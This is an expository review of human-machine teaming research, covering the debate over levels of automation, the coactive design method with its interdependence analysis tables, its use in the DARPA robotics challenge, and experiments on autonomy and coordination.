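Hard dependencies come from a lack of capacity. If a robot can lift fifty pounds and the beam weighs eighty, it needs help. Soft dependencies arise where a party could manage alone but would do better with help, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain or offers to pick up a prescription. The authors say that, in their experience, great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle soft dependencies. They give no measurements, but the distinction shows a weakness in function allocation. A designer who looks only for tasks that a machine can't do will find fewer of them as the machine improves, and may conclude that the machine doesn't need to interact with anyone.

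Even a perfect division of labour does not ensure that partners can coordinate, as Clark's example of the duet shows. The score of a piano duet assigns every note to one player or the other, but two pianists who had each perfected their part alone could still play badly together. Each has to hear the other, anticipate when the other will slow down, and be able to cue the other with a nod or a breath. Johnson and colleagues derive observability, predictability and directability from needs like these.

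The definition of interdependence is very broad, which is a weakness. The paper applies it to a railway engine and a cargo car. When the job is to move freight, the two are interdependent because the car can't move without the engine and the engine needs the car to hold the cargo. Klein and colleagues had required the parties to a joint activity to intend to work together, but a cargo car has no intentions. The National Academies committee excluded the soldier's gun from the team for lack of interdependence, yet the gun seems to be in much the same position as the cargo car. Interdependence in this broad sense can help a designer decide what to build, but it can't establish whether a machine is a teammate, and an engineer could use the whole vocabulary to make a better tool.

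### The defence of levels

In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a lead article on the subject by David Kaber, who had developed one of the scales with Endsley, along with commentaries by other researchers. Kaber admitted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results. He proposed describing each level in finer detail and was reluctant to discard the approach before designers had a replacement. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes reactions ranging from the view that the framework was approaching a crisis to John Lee's milder view that designers need more perspectives than "who does what".

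Critics had been harsh by then. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, had attacked common ideas about autonomy, and the National Academies committee cites that article among those accusing the levels of being unscientific, fixed, and based on the assumption that people and machines are interchangeable. The committee, which Endsley chaired, says that she and Kaber refuted these claims with four points:

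- Levels give a definite meaning to "semi-autonomous", by showing the different ways in which people and machines can share control of a function.
- They provide a systematic way to determine how automation affects people's workload, performance and awareness of the situation.
- They can change over time.
- Designers have to decide how much to automate, whatever they think of the scales.

Experiments can test only the second point. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, Onnasch and colleagues found that as automation increased, people's workload fell and routine performance improved, but their situation awareness declined and they did worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A designer who knows about it can plan for the failure, perhaps by automating how information is collected and leaving the decision to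 a person. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that some adjustments to this trade-off model would answer some of Kaber's worries about its usefulness in design.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubted that the trade-off applies to the kind of work that matters most. In twenty years of studying complex industrial control in realistic simulators, they had found that models of this sort predicted little. Only four of the 18 studies used participants who weren't students, and one of those four used military personnel working outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these four separately and added an experiment with licensed nuclear operators. Among air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no reliable effect on any of six measures. Among the nuclear operators, situation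 awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the trade-off implies.

This is a serious objection, but five studies are not many. Most of the entries in their comparison are zeros, meaning that the study found no statistically significant difference. Small studies would often find none even if the trade-off were real. In *A Reply to Jamieson and Skraaning (2019)*, Wickens (2020) continued to defend the trade-off, using the example of an automated system that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. The evidence seems good enough to warn that more automation can leave people less prepared for its failure, but it is too limited to predict how much less prepared a professional crew would be.

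### Which criticisms survive

Designers can set a different level of automation for each function and change it during the work, so the criticism that levels are fixed is wrong. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley treats the level as one of several choices designers must make.

It is also unfair to accuse the people who developed the levels of automation of believing in the substitution myth. Parasuraman and his co-authors wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Sheridan and Verplank expected more sophisticated computers to increase the need for good interaction with people. Much of the experimental evidence against the myth comes from studies that varied the level of automation and measured what happened to the operator, so team-player researchers rely partly on the tradition they reject when they argue that automation changes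 human work.

The objection to a single scale has held up better, and some of its support comes from practice. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written explicit levels of automation into their cockpit policies, which several later abandoned. Pilots choose the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently, and the many combinations don't fall into a simple order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), Sheridan himself wrote in 2018 that he had never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation".

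Shneiderman also rejects the single scale of levels of automation. In *Rising above the Levels of Automation* (2022), a chapter of his book on human-centred AI, he argues that it limits designers' imagination. The scale's failure is therefore no reason to prefer teammates to supertools.

The most important objection for the team-player case is that a level of automation leaves out what people and machines need from each other, and none of the four points answers it. The National Academies committee more or less concedes this. It found few methods for analysing human-machine interactions in detail, and named the techniques of Johnson and his colleagues among several promising efforts to supply them. It also reported that intermediate levels improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the problems of an operator who is out of the loop. When Jamieson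 and Skraaning worked on concepts for highly automated nuclear plants, they found that levels left open, for example, whether the crew should deal with many separate automated agents or one that represents them all, and whether one operator should talk to the automation privately or the whole crew should hear.

They thought a theory that concentrates on teamwork or trust alone could narrow designers' thinking just as the levels had. The evidence for interdependence as a guide to design was also limited. Johnson and colleagues claimed in 2011 that interdependence has a great deal of predictive power, but they supported this with one hypothetical example. Researchers had at least tested the levels in experiments.

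The two approaches may be more compatible than the argument suggests. By Kaber's account, Johnson and his colleagues' article in the 2018 exchange proposed coactive design for defining automation through its interaction with people, and an analysis of interdependence for deciding what to automate. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) proposed that designers use levels of automation early on, to identify feasible ways of dividing the work and estimate their effects. They would start coactive design once they knew what each party could do and how the work would flow, and continue it through testing.

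*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) used an eight-level NASA scale to design controls for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. The researchers built one interface in which the system proposes tasks and another in which it pursues goals set by the operator. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario of increasing urgency and had no overall preference, so the researchers mixed the levels and asked two more experts to evaluate the result. In the mixed design, the system sorts incoming information largely by itself but needs approval for dangerous actions. The researchers also had to specify several things that no level supplies, including the reasons behind each proposal, a view of the unfiltered data and a visible countdown for vetoes. Four experts are too few to establish that the design works, and one disadvantage the researchers list is that an operator may lose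 track of who is in control.

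## How is a system designed around interdependence?

Coactive design is a method for working out what people and machines need from each other in a particular job, and for building a system that provides it. Johnson and colleagues developed it because research on teamwork gave engineers little they could use. Much of that research listed features of good teams, such as clear roles and effective communication, which are too general to program into a robot. Johnson and colleagues chose "coactive" to suggest that each party's actions affect and constrain the other's.

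Designers who follow the method identify the interdependence in the job, select and implement mechanisms to support it, and evaluate how each change affects the rest of the system. The evaluation often reveals new problems, so they usually repeat the three processes.

### The three requirements

Two people carrying a sofa downstairs need to see how the other is coping, know when the other will take the next step, and be able to call a halt. Coactive design turns these needs into requirements for observability, predictability and directability, which apply to both the human and the autonomous system.

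A party is observable if others can see the relevant parts of its status and what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. It must also notice and interpret others' signals. A party is predictable if others can reasonably rely on its actions when they plan their own, and it must take their actions into account in return. A party is directable if it can influence what others do and they can influence what it does. Influence includes commands, suggestions and warnings. For example, a robot that reports a low battery is mildly directing its operator.

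Johnson and colleagues match these requirements to the ten challenges of 2004 as follows:

| Requirement | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Observability | 5 (showing status and intentions), 6 (interpreting signals), 9 (managing attention) |
| Predictability | 1 (the Basic Compact), 2 (adequate models of the others), 3 (mutual predictability) |
| Directability | 4 (directability), 7 (negotiating goals) |

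They think challenge 8, a collaborative approach to planning and autonomy, is present throughout the method. They don't directly address challenge 10, the cost of coordination, but they think the analysis helps designers focus on where better coordination would be most useful.

This makes the theory of joint activity much easier to build from, but it loses part of the theory. The Basic Compact becomes a prior agreement that makes a party predictable, such as a rule that the robot always asks before it drives over something doubtful. A robot can follow that rule without being committed to anything. Challenge 2 also becomes easier to meet. A good partner in the cockpit would work out what this particular pilot doesn't expect, but under the coactive version, an interface element that operators learn in training may be enough. The designer then has to guess what operators will fail to expect,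 because the machine won't work it out during the job.

Other researchers had found the same three problems under different names. Johnson and his co-authors cite a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen of a science team that worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists couldn't watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to resolve ambiguous problems. They were also unsure why it made certain decisions, and they had no authority over actions only the robot could perform.

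Designers aim for enough of each of the three to support the particular relationships they have chosen, rather than as much as possible, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. So they first have to know what those relationships are.

### Filling in the table

Designers identify interdependencies mainly with the interdependence analysis table. In the left column, they break the job down into tasks and subtasks, as in an ordinary task analysis. In the next column, they list the capacities each subtask requires, which may be knowledge, skills or abilities such as sensing something or making a decision. One subtask often needs several capacities, and each gets its own row.

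The remaining columns hold the different ways in which the team could divide the roles. Each alternative has one column for the performer, who does the main work, and one for every other member, who might support the performer. For a robot and an operator, designers would normally consider the robot performing with the operator's support, and then the reverse. They rate every cell with a colour, and the colours mean different things in the two kinds of column:

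| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Has to help if the work is to get done |
| Red | Has no capacity | Can't help |

A robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is a yellow performer, and a person who could point out the mug is a yellow supporter. Red is a problem in a performer's column but may be harmless in a supporter's column, where it only means that the performer has to manage alone. Green in a supporter's column is easy to overlook. It means that the performer doesn't need help but might finish sooner with it, for example if a robot can work out the shortest route faster than the person it is travelling with.

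Suppose the designers of the rescue robot fill in four rows for crossing the rubble and closing the valve:

| Required capacity | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a route | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| Choose safe footholds | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Keep its balance | Green | Red | Red | |
| Turn a stiff valve | Orange | Red | Red | |

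The designers have left two cells blank because an operator with a slow connection can't balance the robot or turn the valve. To read the rest of the table, they would follow three guidelines from Johnson and colleagues, which tell them to look for three things: a team member who lacks a capacity that another can provide, a member who is unreliable where another can make up for it, and overlapping capacities, where help is optional but may be worth having.

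The foothold row fits the guideline about reliability. The robot's sensors misread some footholds and the operator misjudges others on camera, but they may not make the same mistakes. Designers would therefore want each to be able to check the other. The route row shows an overlap, so the operator might use knowledge of the building to suggest a shortcut. Nobody can help the robot with its balance, so the engineers need to make sure the balancing software works. The valve is a more serious problem, because the robot isn't strong enough and the operator can't add any force. No interface will fix that, so the team needs a stronger arm or a lever.

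A task-allocation chart would only have assigned these four to the robot or the operator. The table lists relationships the designers could support, but it doesn't show which ones to choose.

### From a colour to a requirement

Once designers have chosen a relationship, they ask who has to observe what, who has to predict what, and who has to be able to direct whom. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. The robot could drive around obstacles but wasn't fully reliable at judging whether they were passable. For instance, it might not be able to tell whether something ahead was rocks. A person looking at a picture often could, so the robot is a yellow performer for this capacity and the person is a yellow supporter.

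Suppose the designers decide to support this relationship. The person needs some view of what the robot's sensors have found in order to interpret an obstacle, which is an observability requirement. Their judgement is useful only if it changes what the robot does, which is a directability requirement. They also have to be able to count on the robot to ask before it proceeds, since otherwise they would have to watch it all the time. This is a predictability requirement.

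Fong met all three with a handheld computer. When the robot was unsure about an obstacle, the computer showed the person an image of it and a yes-or-no question, and the robot acted on the answer. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself, so it could benefit from the person's help without depending on it.

Many other mechanisms would have worked, such as letting the person draw a path around the obstacle. The main criterion for choosing one is whether it meets the requirements. A designer can also look for one mechanism that serves several relationships. A regular progress report, for example, serves both a colleague who needs to know how far a job has got and one who only needs to know when it ends. Johnson and his co-authors expect this part of the method to remain more of an art than a science.

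The time limit shows why designers also have to evaluate each change. It keeps the robot from waiting forever, but the person now has to know how long the robot will wait and what it will do afterwards. Someone who believes it will stay put until they answer may take a phone call and come back to find it stuck on the rocks. The mechanism met one predictability requirement but created another. Johnson and his co-authors treat the belief that adding a mechanism changes nothing else as a version of the substitution myth.

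In Fong's design, the person supports the robot's perception and its decisions. Coactive design lets any party support any other at any stage of the work, including sensing and physical action. People often do this for each other, such as by holding a door open for someone whose hands are full. A machine might likewise help with something its operator is bad at, such as working out where a robot's arm can reach.

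### The hose task

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, the first phase of the DARPA contest. Each team remotely operated a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. The robot had three tasks: walking over mud, hills and debris; driving a car along a road with obstacles; and picking up a hose, attaching it to a spigot and turning on a valve. Each task had five versions, with 30 minutes for each attempt, and the teams didn't know the details in advance.

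DARPA imposed a delay of at least half a second on communication with the robot. It also limited bandwidth, saying it wanted to encourage teams to make their robots autonomous. Johnson's team was instead willing to accept a worse bandwidth score to get the operator's help.

The team's table for picking up the hose covered two alternatives, one with the robot as the performer and one with the operator. Four of the capacities show how differently the ratings could affect the design:

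| Capacity | Robot | Operator | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out footsteps | Could do it | Could add little because of the delay | Worked hard on making the walking software reliable |
| Recognise the hose | Couldn't do it | Could do it easily | Left it to the operator |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Supported both, and let each help the other |
| Verify the grasp | Couldn't do it | Could do it with a good enough view | Built a view from any angle |

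Johnson's team left the hose to the operator to save engineering time as well as for reliability. The teams had nine months to prepare, and the table gave Johnson's team a reason not to spend any of that time on software for recognising hoses. But the robot now depended on the operator for the hose's location, which it needed to walk to the hose and grasp it, so the operator needed a way to provide that location.

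The team's answer was a virtual hose, which the operator dragged into place on the live video or on a three-dimensional model of the scene. The robot's software used the virtual hose's position to plan where to step and stand. As the robot moved, its estimate of its own position became slightly wrong, and the virtual hose drifted away from the real one. The operator could see this error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. Over the five runs, the operator made 34 of these adjustments after first placing the virtual hose, and the team thought that ignoring the drift could easily have ruined a run.

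When the robot picked the hose up from a table, its hand covered the hose, so its head camera was little use for verifying the grasp. The team built a second view of the three-dimensional model that the operator could turn to any angle. The operator changed perspective an average of 34 times per hose task and used this view for 87% of the commands issued through the two views.

Positioning the hand was hard for the operator because each arm had six joints to coordinate. The robot could use inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles needed to put a hand in a given place. So the team displayed a virtual arm, which the operator dragged to where the hand should go. It showed the position the real arm would take before anything moved, and it turned from green to red if the arm couldn't get there. Here the robot was supporting the operator, and the virtual arm met all three requirements by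 letting the operator observe the real arm's limits, predict its movement and direct it.

The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of all arm commands in the five runs, but the team had kept the older controls, which moved one joint at a time. The operator needed them in three of the five runs, all of which the team says would otherwise have failed. A designer who judged features by how often people used them would have removed the joint controls.

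Shneiderman would approve of much of this design. Dragging a virtual hose across a screen is much like dragging a file to the trash can, and the operator doesn't have to think of Atlas as a colleague. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether meeting the three requirements makes a machine a teammate, but the virtual arm works equally well either way.

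### Why the script failed

The hose task was limited enough that the team could imagine automating all of it. They tried automating just one part, grasping and lifting the hose. They recorded the sequence of actions from a successful attempt and had the robot play it back.

The script failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't verify its own grasp and the operator had no chance to verify it while the script ran. If the hand had closed on nothing, the robot would carry on and lift nothing. Each recorded action had worked once, but the script had removed the interdependence between robot and operator that made the task reliable. The team could have predicted this from the table, which showed that only the operator could verify a grasp.

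Their next version played the script one step at a time and displayed each action before the robot performed it. This restored observability and predictability, and the operator could now check the grasp. But an operator who saw that the hand was about to miss could only abort and write a new script. This happened too often because the robot still did not position its hand with full reliability. Woods and Sarter had described the same problem in the cockpit.

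In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip an upcoming step. The team used 50 scripts over the five hose runs, about ten in each. Half ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused the scripts nine times to check on them and corrected seven of their actions. Even so, 8 of the 50 scripts failed to achieve their purpose, and the team recovered from all eight by retrying, adjusting something or using another approach.

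Those eight recoveries matter more than their number suggests. If each script had a 16% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of ten in a row running without a failure would be about 17%. A system that couldn't recover would then have failed most of its runs, even with an operator correcting the scripts as they ran.

The team had a similar experience in the driving task, when the car left the road on a sharp turn and had to back up to avoid a building. The automatic routine for selecting reverse failed because the bump had shaken the robot out of position. The operator could see what had happened and put the car in reverse by other means.

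These figures come from the team's own account of its system, which finished first in the contest. They show how much the operator used each mechanism, but the team didn't run the same tasks without the mechanisms, and its claim about the three runs is a judgement, not a measurement. The figures also don't show that other engineers needed the method to think of a virtual arm, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with such things unaided. They say their approach adds a repeatable procedure and a reasonable way to evaluate the results.

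### Later versions of the method

The Florida group used coactive design again for its operator interface in the 2015 stage of the contest, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis that applies the method to newer machines. The thesis's operators are experts who develop, debug and adapt a humanoid's behaviours on the real robot, and the method directly motivated the interfaces they use to write and supervise those behaviours. The 2013 operator could edit a script during a run. Here the joint activity also includes writing the behaviours beforehand, so operators need to see why one went wrong.

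*Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023), from a related project, uses a simpler chart to analyse how a humanoid approaches a task and opens a door. Arrows show dependencies and the flow of information, and a single scale colours each component from green, if it generally works, to red, if it is missing or never works. Yellow, orange and red components show where to improve the system. The chart is probably quicker to read than the original table and is well suited to finding faults. But a designer who looks only for faults will ignore the green components, and some green entries in the original table are opportunities for a supporter to speed up work that the performer can already do.

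Tai (2021), in *Coactive Design in Systems Engineering*, tried to fit the table into established engineering practice by building it into a general process for engineering large systems. Tai tried out the process in a paper case study of a search-and-rescue team, using elements of the US Defense Department's standard framework for describing system architectures. Tai concluded that the method helps because it makes designers analyse the system's tasks in detail and ahead of time.

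The 2014 table covers whether a team member can help, but not whether they will. Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, who also co-wrote the 2014 paper, addressed this at Delft University of Technology with their Interdependence and Trust Analysis, which covers each member's willingness and any external factors as well as competence. An operator in charge of six robots may be able to identify an obstacle for one of them but be too busy to answer. Including willingness restores a part of the Basic Compact that was lost when the compact became a form of predictability.

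A larger change was to make the analysis usable by machines while they work. Designers fill in a table before they build the system, and the robot does not use it. In an earlier paper, Matthew Johnson, Micael Vignati and Daniel Duran had proposed principles for analysing interdependence, including that designers should treat all work as joint work, even if one agent may end up doing it alone. In *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), researchers at the Florida institute turned these principles into "joint activity graphs", which software can execute.

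A joint activity graph describes an activity by five things:

- *J*, the smaller activities that make it up, each with a graph of its own
- *s*, a synthesis function, which combines the results of those activities into a result for the whole
- *I*, the inputs the activity needs
- *O*, the outputs it produces
- *B*, the bindings, which record where one activity's output serves as another's input

For the rescue robot, *J* might contain "find the valve" and "close the valve". The input could be the room number, and the output whether the valve is shut. One binding would pass the valve's location from the first to the second. The synthesis function might take the minimum of the two results, so the whole job succeeds only as well as its weaker half. If there were two valves and closing either would stop the leak, the designer could use the maximum instead.

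The bindings help with deciding who needs to be told what, a problem that runs through the ten challenges. If a drone is looking for the valve and the robot is going to close it, the binding shows that the robot needs the location, so nobody has to broadcast it to the whole team. The graph deliberately leaves out the team's members and strategy. A program called an engine tracks who is doing what during the job, so the same graph still applies if the drone drops out and the robot has to search for itself. The graph also assumes that activities can happen in parallel unless something prevents it, whereas many planning methods were designed for a single agent.

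The researchers demonstrated the graphs in games of capture the flag, played by mixed teams of uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles that had to adapt when their team, surroundings or activity changed. A machine can report to the engine whenever it starts or finishes something. A person would have to do the same, or the machines would have to infer when the person had started or finished from what they can observe, which is the old difficulty of reading human signals.

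The same paper draws on a broader framework by Johnson and others, which groups interdependence by its source: the team's state, structure, skills and strategy. Two people who share a hammer depend on each other because of its state, since only one can use it at a time. They may only need to see when it is free, whereas two people lifting a couch need an agreed signal to lift. The framework gives designers more places to look for relationships than a list of tasks would. The paper also cites Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw's argument that understanding interdependence is the key to describing human-machine teamwork in a general and practical way. Designers have to supply that understanding themselves, and the paper names this as a major challenge in defining a graph.

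### Who fills in the colours

Coactive design depends on ratings that the method leaves to the designers' judgement. A yellow rating means less than perfect reliability, which could describe a robot that fails once in a thousand attempts or one that fails every other time. Two analysts could easily disagree about where yellow ends and orange begins. In the hose task, the people rating the robot had written much of its software and had watched it fail. A hospital rating a diagnostic system it had bought would know far less about it.

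Overlooking a capacity is worse than giving it the wrong colour, because an overlooked capacity has no row. The need for a "Verify the grasp" row is obvious to anyone who has seen a robot walk off without the hose, but somebody had to think of including it. The designers of the A-320's flight computer would have needed a row for keeping the altitude limits when the runway changes.

Fong's robot asks for help only when it is unsure, so it has to detect when it is unsure. If it confidently mistakes a boulder for a bush, it will drive on without asking. This capacity is easy to leave out of a design, but Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson included self-assessment in their list of eight characteristics of a good partner in joint activity, along with others such as communicating considerately and showing progress. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) draws on that list and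 on joint activity theory to develop questionnaires about how cooperative people find an AI system. Designers could use them alongside counts of pauses and corrections when they evaluate a change. Because the questionnaires measure users' perceptions, though, a confidently mistaken robot might score quite well until it hit an obstacle.

The tables also grow quickly with team size. If any member might be the performer, a team of two needs two alternatives with two columns each, or four ratings for every capacity. A team of five needs five alternatives with five columns each, or 25 ratings. A job with 40 capacities would take 160 ratings for the pair and 1,000 for the team of five, not counting any assessment of whether two supporters together could do what neither could do alone. Most of the published examples have one person and one robot.

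Software might help with this. SRI's *Designing better human-machine teams* describes "automated coactive design", which SRI connects with work on using language models to design teams for military command. One SRI researcher suggests that the method could give supervisors new and counterintuitive ideas about managing airspace crowded with delivery drones and air taxis. A program could fill in a thousand cells faster than an analyst. But language models sometimes make things up, and the title of one of the project's conference papers refers to reducing this problem. Someone would still have to check the ratings against what the machines and people can do.

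Even correct ratings go out of date. Johnson and colleagues note that their hose table describes one moment in development. The operator could recognise the hose only because the team had already built an interface with video, and before that the cell would have been red. They also wrote that recognition software "would never be as reliable as the human" at this task. That judgment was a sensible basis for a nine-month project in 2013, but a team starting now would have to test current vision software before rating it. The operator's ratings can also get worse if the operator loses manual skills, as Bainbridge described.

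This is harder with an AI agent that works from written instructions, because its developer may replace the underlying model at any time, and its users may never have known exactly what it could do. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) recommends coactive design for such agents, but says that putting it into practice is complex and requires sophisticated models of shared context and real-time coordination.

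Each hose run involved one operator and one robot and lasted half an hour at most. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) starts from the same three requirements and examines how people and agents can meet them when work spans many participants, documents and sessions. Suppose an agent keeps a note from March that the client wants the cheapest option. A colleague who joins the project in June can open the note, predict that the agent will act on it, and tell the agent to do something else. But neither she nor the agent can tell from the note whether the client has changed their mind since March.

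## Does more autonomy require more teaming design?

Suppose the engineers keep improving the rescue robot until it can recognise a hose, check its own grasp and find its way out of the building. Most of the robot's column in the interdependence analysis table would turn green, and the engineers might expect to have less coordination to design. Johnson and Vera think they will have more. They don't set out their argument in steps, but it seems to need these four:

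1. When a machine becomes more capable, people give it less bounded work.
2. People still set the goals of that work, deal with exceptions and answer for the results.
3. The machine and the people around it therefore depend on each other in more ways, and a failure of coordination does more damage.
4. People can't cheaply make up for missing coordination themselves, so designers have to build support for it into the machine.

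If all four steps are true, designers of more autonomous machines have to do more teaming design. None of the steps requires the machine to be a teammate. Michael Rayo would drop both "tool" and "teammate" as guides to design, but he still said in the McCarthy exchange that a machine must observe the Basic Compact and be observable, predictable and directable.

### Where the argument comes from

In 2013, Bradshaw and colleagues separated two meanings of autonomy. A machine is self-sufficient if it can take care of itself, and self-directed if it is free from outside control. If a machine has more freedom than ability, people are likely to trust it too much. If it has less, some of its ability is wasted, as with the early Mars rovers, which a large team of NASA engineers managed in detail because the consequences of a mistake were so serious. Engineers tend to increase ability and freedom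 together. But when a machine has plenty of both, people often can't tell what it is doing or when it will finish, and Bradshaw and colleagues thought this problem would remain even if the two were perfectly matched.

One of their seven "myths" is that full autonomy, once achieved, removes the need for people and machines to collaborate. They replied that nearly all of the most challenging autonomous systems of the time, including military drones, planetary rovers and disaster robots, had human experts in crucial roles. This is good evidence about machines in 2013. They also claimed that the experts weren't there merely to make up for the machines' limits. The argument depends on this claim, but their examples can't show it because all of those machines had serious limits.

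Johnson and Vera added an account of what a machine would need. Their framework has four parts, which the Florida group also used to classify sources of interdependence:

- **State** is what the parties need to know about each other, the surroundings and the team, such as whether the drone's battery is nearly flat.
- **Structure** is how the work and the team fit together. Two robots that search different floors can simply add up their results. If one has to open a door before the other can go through, the second depends on the first. If one lifts rubble while the other props up the ceiling, each has to keep responding to the other.
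- **Skills** are the means of coordinating, mainly observability, predictability and directability.
- **Strategy** is knowing when to use those skills, for example what to report and when to ask for help.

Designers can settle some of the coordination when they build the machine, and the team can settle more when it plans the job, but the rest has to wait until the work is under way. This helps explain why more open-ended work might need more teaming design. If a robot only closes one valve, its engineers can decide in advance what it should report and to whom. A robot that may have to do anything in the building needs some way to work this out during the job.

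In 2019, Johnson and Vera thought machines were very poor at teamwork. Systems collected huge amounts of data about themselves and their surroundings but little about the people they worked with, and engineers fixed the structure of the work in advance. People had to supply nearly all the strategy. Johnson and Vera considered a dog or a two-year-old child a more capable teammate than the most sophisticated technology then in use.

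The National Academies committee's third reason for keeping the team metaphor is that the need for coordination increases with a technology's capabilities. The committee credits this observation to Johnson, Vignati and Duran and did not test it. Matthew Johnson is an author of most of the works that make this case, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

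### The autonomy paradox

Much of the evidence comes from the US military. *The autonomy paradox* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) named the problem that systems meant to reduce the need for human operators require more people to support them. Its main example is the uncrewed aircraft, which needs several shifts of operators, maintainers and intelligence analysts on the ground.

The article gives no staffing figures, and the example is weaker than it looks. Of the nearly 20,000 robots and remotely operated vehicles sent to Iraq and Afghanistan, the vast majority still had human handlers. A drone flown from the ground needs a crew because it has too little autonomy. The analysts are needed because drones collect far more video than anyone did before. More autonomy in flight wouldn't reduce their work, and might well add to it.

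The article also quotes a law proposed by Robin Murphy, a computer scientist who studies rescue robots. It holds that any robot will fall short of the autonomy its designers aimed for, and that this will create or worsen a shortage of ways for it to coordinate with people. The law gives designers a good reason to plan for coordination because autonomy tends to fall short, but Johnson and Vera's argument requires coordination to matter even when autonomy succeeds.

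Johnson and Vera's own military example is the US Navy's littoral combat ship, which its designers hoped would almost sail itself. It needed about 55 sailors, roughly a third of the crew of a slightly larger frigate, so it did reduce staffing, contrary to the paradox. But each sailor trained for 18 months instead of six, so the crew's total training time was about the same as the frigate's. The sailors also had to be more senior, with an average age of 30 rather than 21. According to Johnson and Vera, the ship could achieve about a third of a frigate's mission goals, so the Navy got roughly the same output per sailor, but each sailor cost more.

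These figures support the general warning in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) that automation doesn't reliably reduce staffing, training or errors, but they don't show that better teaming design would have helped. Johnson and Vera admit that they have no data on how much effort the ship's designers put into teaming, though they think it safe to say that it was small.

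A planning program for NASA's Mars rovers is better evidence because its designers changed how it coordinated with people and saw the result. In 2002, NASA fielded software that could produce the best schedule for a day's 500 to 700 planned activities, with a similar number of constraints, at the press of a button. The engineers who used it called it "the blender" because it moved everything around, which made plans hard to check or modify. They also couldn't express every constraint the scientists had in mind. The project nearly dropped the software before the rovers landed.

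The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place. Specialists in human-computer interaction added one, but after watching the engineers plan, they decided that pinning was the wrong remedy. The engineers wanted the program to improve the schedule while preserving as much of their arrangement as possible. This required a new algorithm that moved activities as little as it could. With it, the engineers planned much faster than anyone had expected, and NASA went on to use the system for later Mars missions and the International Space Station.

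This case supports the fourth step quite well. Making the planner more capable had made it harder to work with, and the designers couldn't fix that by changing only the interface. But it is a single case, and Shneiderman could call the improved planner an excellent supertool.

### An experiment with coloured blocks

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested part of the argument directly in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, using a simple computer game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent each move a character around nine rooms to find coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. The players can't see each other, and each sees only the blocks in the room they are in.

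The researchers wanted to rule out the obvious ways for autonomy to fail. They made an agent that never made a mistake, remembered everything it had seen, and searched in the way most human players did. It told its partner when it had finished an assigned task, and nothing else. They then varied how much it did alone:

| Condition | What the person commanded | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
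| 1 | Single actions, such as entering a room | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Finding or delivering a colour | Which room to search |
| 4 | Achieving the whole goal, with one command | Everything |

Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played once in each condition. The researchers predicted that more autonomy would make the agent less of a burden and harder to follow, and that the second effect would eventually outweigh the first. They therefore expected that the fully autonomous agent would not produce the best team.

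The students found the agent less demanding as it became more autonomous, and they gave it fewer commands. They also found it harder to tell what it was doing and would do next. Both trends were clear, though the effect on performance was much less so. Average completion times improved and then got worse, as predicted, but the differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from one run to the next, whereas a typical mistake added perhaps 30 seconds.

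The researchers point out that full autonomy was not the fastest condition for 83% of the students. That is not far above the 75% expected if the four conditions were equally good, since each would then be fastest for about a quarter of the students. In a group of 24, a result of 83% or more would happen by chance about one time in four.

The errors give somewhat better support. In condition 4, the agent blocked the person from entering a room far more often than in any other condition, and the two players spent time holding blocks of the same colour, which wasted one player's effort. Players also lost ten blocks, five in condition 4 and three in condition 1, but that is too few to compare. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students chose condition 3 and only 17% chose condition 4. They also significantly preferred playing in condition 3. One student's reason was that the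 agent was "automatic, but still have control", which could also describe a supertool.

A more basic limitation of the experiment is that no condition gave the agent any help with coordination. If the agent in condition 4 had announced which block it was fetching, that alone might have removed most of the duplicated effort. The researchers left out such help to show what happens when designers neglect interdependence. But without it, the results are as compatible with settling for less autonomy as with adding coordination. The job also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment couldn't test whether people give a more capable machine more open-ended work.

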